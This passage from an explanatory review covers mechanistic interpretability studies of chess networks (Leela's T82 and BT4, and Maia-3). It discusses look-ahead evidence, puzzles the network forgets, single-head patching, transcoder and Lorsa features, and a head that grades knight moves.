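The disagreement is partly about what "look-ahead" means. By Jenner and colleagues' definition, a learned pattern that includes the rook's arrival on h4 could count. They would call comparing several lines of play "search", and they don't claim that T82 does this. The commenter wants "look-ahead" to mean a procedure that also works on combinations the network has never seen, and none of the ablations tests whether T82 has one.

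### When T82 finds the move and then drops it

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that T82 solves, while Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that it gets wrong after apparently finding the answer. They read a policy from each layer by switching off the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers and passing the result to the network's usual output. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

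Most of the earlier signs of look-ahead are still there. Patching the 3rd move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. A probe identifies the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same weight in L12H12 again lowers the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, even though the move starts with a lower probability. In one puzzle, it cuts the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

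Sandmann and colleagues also tested how often this weight decides the top move. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them when they zeroed the weight, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Zeroing the weight and also cutting the corresponding link in another head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%, which fits the idea that a second head can partly replace L12H12.

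A preference for safe play seems to override the move. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and T82 usually chooses a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. T82 therefore may not play the move even when information can pass from the 3rd move's square to the 1st.

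These results make it less likely that the signs of look-ahead appear only because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with correct answers. They don't settle the argument about pattern recognition, since a late preference for safety could override a recognised pattern as easily as a calculated line. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, the L12H12 ablation and the probes, but not the piece movement ablation, so the 60% figure still comes from Jenner and colleagues alone.

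## What single heads and learned features do in Leela and Maia-3

Jenner and colleagues cut all the heads for a piece at once, so their 60% figure measures the combined effect of 22 to 29 heads. It doesn't show what any one of those heads does, or whether a head with a knight-shaped pattern does anything specific to knights. Later work on T82, BT4 and Maia-3 examined individual heads and smaller components.

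### Patching T82's heads one by one

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz patched T82's heads individually, using Jenner and colleagues' puzzles. He sorted the puzzles into numbered sets by which moves land on the same square. In set 112, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square and the 3rd lands elsewhere, as in the running example. In set 111, all three moves land on the same square. In set 122, only the 2nd and 3rd do, and in set 123, all three squares are different.

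L12H12 has the largest effect in any of these sets. Patching it in set 112 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average. It has a smaller effect in the other three sets. L11H10 and L11H13 stand out in set 111 but have little effect in the others. In sets 122 and 123, no head has a strong effect.

Cruz marked the piece movement heads on his maps of these results with the letters K, B and R. The caption lists K as "king", but Jenner and colleagues counted knight, bishop and rook heads, but no king heads. K therefore almost certainly means knight, although chess notation uses N for knights and K for kings.

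The written discussion doesn't use the marks. It singles out five heads (L12H12, L12H17, L13H3, L11H10 and L11H13) without linking any of them to a piece. But the results show that no single piece movement head has an average effect above 0.73 in the three-move puzzles, and none has a strong effect in sets 122 and 123.

A small effect from cutting one head is compatible with a large effect from cutting the heads together, since other heads for the same piece can make up for the missing one. The averages also mix puzzles about different pieces, because Cruz sorted the results by square and not by the piece that moves. A knight head that matters only when a knight moves would look weak in a set full of rook and queen moves. Sorting the same results by the piece that makes the 3rd move would better test whether the heads have piece-specific functions.

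L11H10 and L11H13 remain unexplained. In five-move puzzles where patching them also had an effect, Cruz zeroed individual attention weights and found that the two heads carry very little information between the squares of the moves. The two results are compatible because patching replaces a head's whole output, including whatever it brings from other squares. In set 111, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player recaptures on the same square. T82 needs information about which pieces attack and defend that square, and these heads might bring it from the squares where those pieces stand. This would suit a piece movement head, but it is only a guess. Cruz says only that their contribution may be subtle or indirect.

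He did find that the heads specialise by type of line. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in lines that don't, and mainly in puzzles longer than three moves. L12H12 can also carry information to the 1st move's target square from the 5th move's target square and, more weakly, from the 7th's. Its effect is strongest when the two moves before the future one share a target square, whether that happens early or late in the line.

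### Movement features in BT4

A single head can carry several kinds of information at once. To try to separate these in BT4, Lin and colleagues trained a substitute for each attention and feed-forward layer. Each substitute approximates its layer's output as a sum of simpler parts, called features, only a few of which are active on any given square.

Their substitute for a feed-forward layer is a transcoder. It takes the vector $x$ that enters the layer at one square and computes

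$$z = \text{TopK}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each number left in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\hat{y}$ approximates the layer's original output.

For attention they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa feature works like a very narrow attention head, with its own attention weights $A_{ij}$ but a single number $v_j$ in place of a value vector. Its activation at square $i$ is

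$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Each term $A_{ij}v_j$ measures how much square $j$ contributed. The researchers trained both kinds of substitute on BT4's activations for 800 million squares from Lichess games.

To interpret a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule by hand and checked the rule against up to 1,000 activations. Precision is the share of activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature was active. An activation counted only if it exceeded 10% of the feature's maximum. These are the features that they list under piece movement and spatial relations:

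| Layer | Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next to the player's king | 100% | 54.9% |
| 5 | A knight's move from the player's knight | 100% | 61.3% |
| 7 | A bishop's move from the player's bishop | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | A bishop's move from the player's bishop | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 0 | Where an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 7 | Same color as the square of the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

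The knight result is strong evidence because two knights together reach only about a sixth of the board on average, so a feature active on random squares would have a precision of roughly 16%. The last feature's 100% precision is less striking because half the board matches the color of the king's square. Its recall is 8.6%, so the rule describes far more squares than the feature responds to. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several narrower features each cover part of what one rule describes.

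These features are more specific than a typical knight head. The knight head in CF-240M kept its pattern with no knights on the board, whereas the knight feature in BT4 is active only near one of the player's own knights and takes its input from that knight's square. The researchers chose the listed features because they were interpretable, so the list doesn't show how common such features are.

Three chess players also rated features on a scale of 1 to 5 for how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Lorsa features averaged 3.73, transcoder features 4.15 and BT4's own feed-forward neurons 2.05. The raters saw where each Lorsa feature was active but not which squares contributed to that activity, so those features were probably harder to recognise.

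Lin and colleagues did not directly compare Lorsa features with the query-key patterns from earlier studies, because a Lorsa activation depends on the values as well as the attention weights. A count of movement features in BT4 therefore couldn't confirm or refute the count of 78 heads in T82.

The researchers tested some of these features in a position where White's queen can capture on h7 with checkmate, protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.75% and slightly prefers a pawn capture. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Zeroing the attention from h7 to d3 in all three lowered the checkmate's probability to 23.35%, a drop of about 0.28 in log odds.

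A stronger intervention subtracted twice each feature's contribution, which reversed the signal instead of only removing it, and lowered the probability to 0.7%. This shows that BT4's choice can respond strongly to these features, but the first intervention better indicates how much it normally relies on them. Similar bishop features in several layers would also help explain why patching one head at a time in T82 has small effects.

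Black has a rook on f7 and a knight on g7 that blocks the rook from reaching h7. The enemy rook feature is accordingly active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the checkmate's probability fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. At least in this position, BT4 can therefore take blockers into account from its first layer, and it uses the result when it evaluates the queen's move.

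### A knight-shaped head in Maia-3

The most detailed study of a single piece movement head is Litman's *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*. Litman studied the smallest Maia-3 network, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers of eight heads, numbered from 0, and looked for the part that recognises knight forks, in which a knight moves and attacks the king and queen at once. The opponent has to deal with the check, and the knight then takes the queen.

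He began with the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues had used to read a policy from T82's middle layers. In about 92% of forks, the forking move's logit first crossed a chosen threshold just after the attention step in layer 5. Only 18% of second-best moves crossed there, so layer 5 isn't simply where the network selects good moves. When he removed the enemy queen, leaving a plain knight check, about 70% of the knight moves still crossed there, although only 34% of these checks were the network's first choice.

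Head 5 in this layer has a knight pattern in its GAB term, the part of the attention score that represents position. In one example, a black knight on e4 can move to f2 and attack the queen on d3 and the king on h1. When f2 attends to d3, GAB contributes 3.05 to the score and the dot product contributes 0.62. When f2 attends to h1, they contribute 3.39 and 1.45. GAB's larger contributions suggest that geometry directs the attention, but they don't prove it, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row of the attention matrix.

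Litman removed the head's whole output to test whether it matters. Across 100 forks, the forking move's logit fell by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in the layer changed it by at most 0.14. If the other moves' logits stayed the same, a fall of 2.78 would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 6%. In an earlier run with an average fall of 2.94, the fork lost first place in 62 of 100 positions. When any other tested head was removed, the fork lost first place in at most 11.

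Every fork in the sample was a knight move, and the head's attention pattern matched how knights move. So although the head looked like a fork detector at this point, it could have been responding to the knight instead.

### From fork detector to grading knight moves

A pawn can also fork a king and queen, so pawn forks test the same tactic with a different piece. Removing the head changed the forking move's logit by only +0.10 on average across 250 pawn forks, so the head doesn't recognise forks in general.

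Each number in these results is the move's logit without the head minus its logit with the head. A negative number therefore means that the head raised the move's logit, and a positive number means that the head lowered it.

He next looked at knight moves that make hollow attacks, meaning attacks on a piece that is defended or can move away. Across 400 moves per target, the average change was −0.11 for attacks on a pawn, −0.01 on a bishop, +0.13 on a rook and +0.56 on a queen. The head slightly supports hollow attacks on pawns and suppresses those on queens. In one position where a knight attack on the queen was useful, the change was −1.13, so the head's effect depends on more than which piece is attacked.

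The last test classified knight moves as good or bad, and as attacking or quiet. A good move was the network's first choice, while a bad move had a probability of at most 2% and ranked below at least ten others. An attacking move created a new attack on a piece that was undefended or worth more than the knight, and a quiet move created no new attack. The test excluded captures, checks, promotions and blunders.

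| Knight move | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Bad | +0.78 ± 0.06 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

The ranges are one standard error. The head supports good knight moves, especially those that make a threat, and suppresses bad ones. Forks are an extreme case of the moves it supports. Its strongest effect in the table is on bad quiet moves, such as taking a knight off a strong central square for no reason, which it suppresses almost three times as much as bad attacking moves. Litman later described its distinctive role as suppressing aimless knight moves.

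Part of the contrast between good and bad moves comes from how he selected them. He used the network's own ranking, so the good group tends to include moves that the head happened to raise, and the bad group tends to include moves that it happened to lower. Any head that affects knight moves would show some contrast. Using ratings from a separate strong engine would avoid this problem.

This affects the comparison between quiet and attacking moves less, because the same ranking rule applies to both. An attack shifts the head's effect in the move's favor by 0.37 among good moves and 0.51 among bad ones. The categories still need work. A knight's attack on a defended queen could count as hollow in one test and real in the other, since a queen is worth more than a knight. He acknowledges that the rules for selecting moves could be better.

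There is good evidence that this head has a function tied to knights, but its attention pattern alone wouldn't have shown that. In the same network, Litman found a GAB pattern that looks just like a bishop's moves but has no relation to where bishop moves become readable with the logit lens. He also notes that he removed the knight head's whole output and didn't test GAB and the dot product separately. The knight pattern may therefore matter less to the result than it appears to.

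### Piece-specific heads at different skill levels

Maia-3 takes a player rating as an input, so one set of weights can imitate players of different strengths. Litman varied this input in a larger version with 23 million parameters and 16 heads per layer, whose head numbers don't correspond to those in the smaller network. L5H2 has a precise knight pattern, and L7H12 has a more diffuse one. Removing either head affects knight forks four to eight times as much at a rating input of 2500 as at 700. At 2500, the two heads account for 30% of the total effect of removing heads one by one.

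An earlier head, L2H8, contributes to forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. Its effect stays between about 0.5 and 0.75 logits at every rating. Litman suggests that it computes something basic, such as which pieces are worth forking, and that the later heads add geometry specific to each piece. The importance of a knight-shaped head can change greatly with the rating while its weights stay the same, so a test at a low rating could have made L5H2 look minor.

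### What carries over to Leela

Maia-3 shares its basic design with T82 and BT4, so Litman's methods should work on Leela. The logit lens already works on Leela with one adjustment. Because T82 normalises each square's vector after every step, Sandmann and colleagues kept the normalisation and scaling steps when they switched off the later layers.

His numbers are less likely to transfer to T82. The small Maia-3 has only 64 heads of all kinds, while T82 has 22 knight heads alone. Removing one of T82's knight heads might do little, even if they all grade knight moves the way Maia-3's head does.

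The training goals also differ. Maia-3 learns to predict what people play, including their mistakes, so it would help to learn which knight moves look pointless to a player of a given rating. T82 learns to match the results of a search, which can favor a quiet knight move that most people would reject. T82 also has no rating input, so the increase in L5H2's effect has no direct equivalent there.

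The interventions also measure different things. Litman removed everything that one head writes to every square, which captures the combined effect of all its functions, while Jenner and colleagues blocked only what a piece's heads read from a single square.

The fork example supports one part of their hypothesis about T82. When f2 reads from d3 and h1, there is no knight on f2 yet, so the head is linking that square to the pieces a knight there would attack, which is the kind of computation they proposed for knight heads. In Maia-3, though, the knight arrives on the next move, while the computation proposed for T82 concerns a piece that arrives only on the third move.
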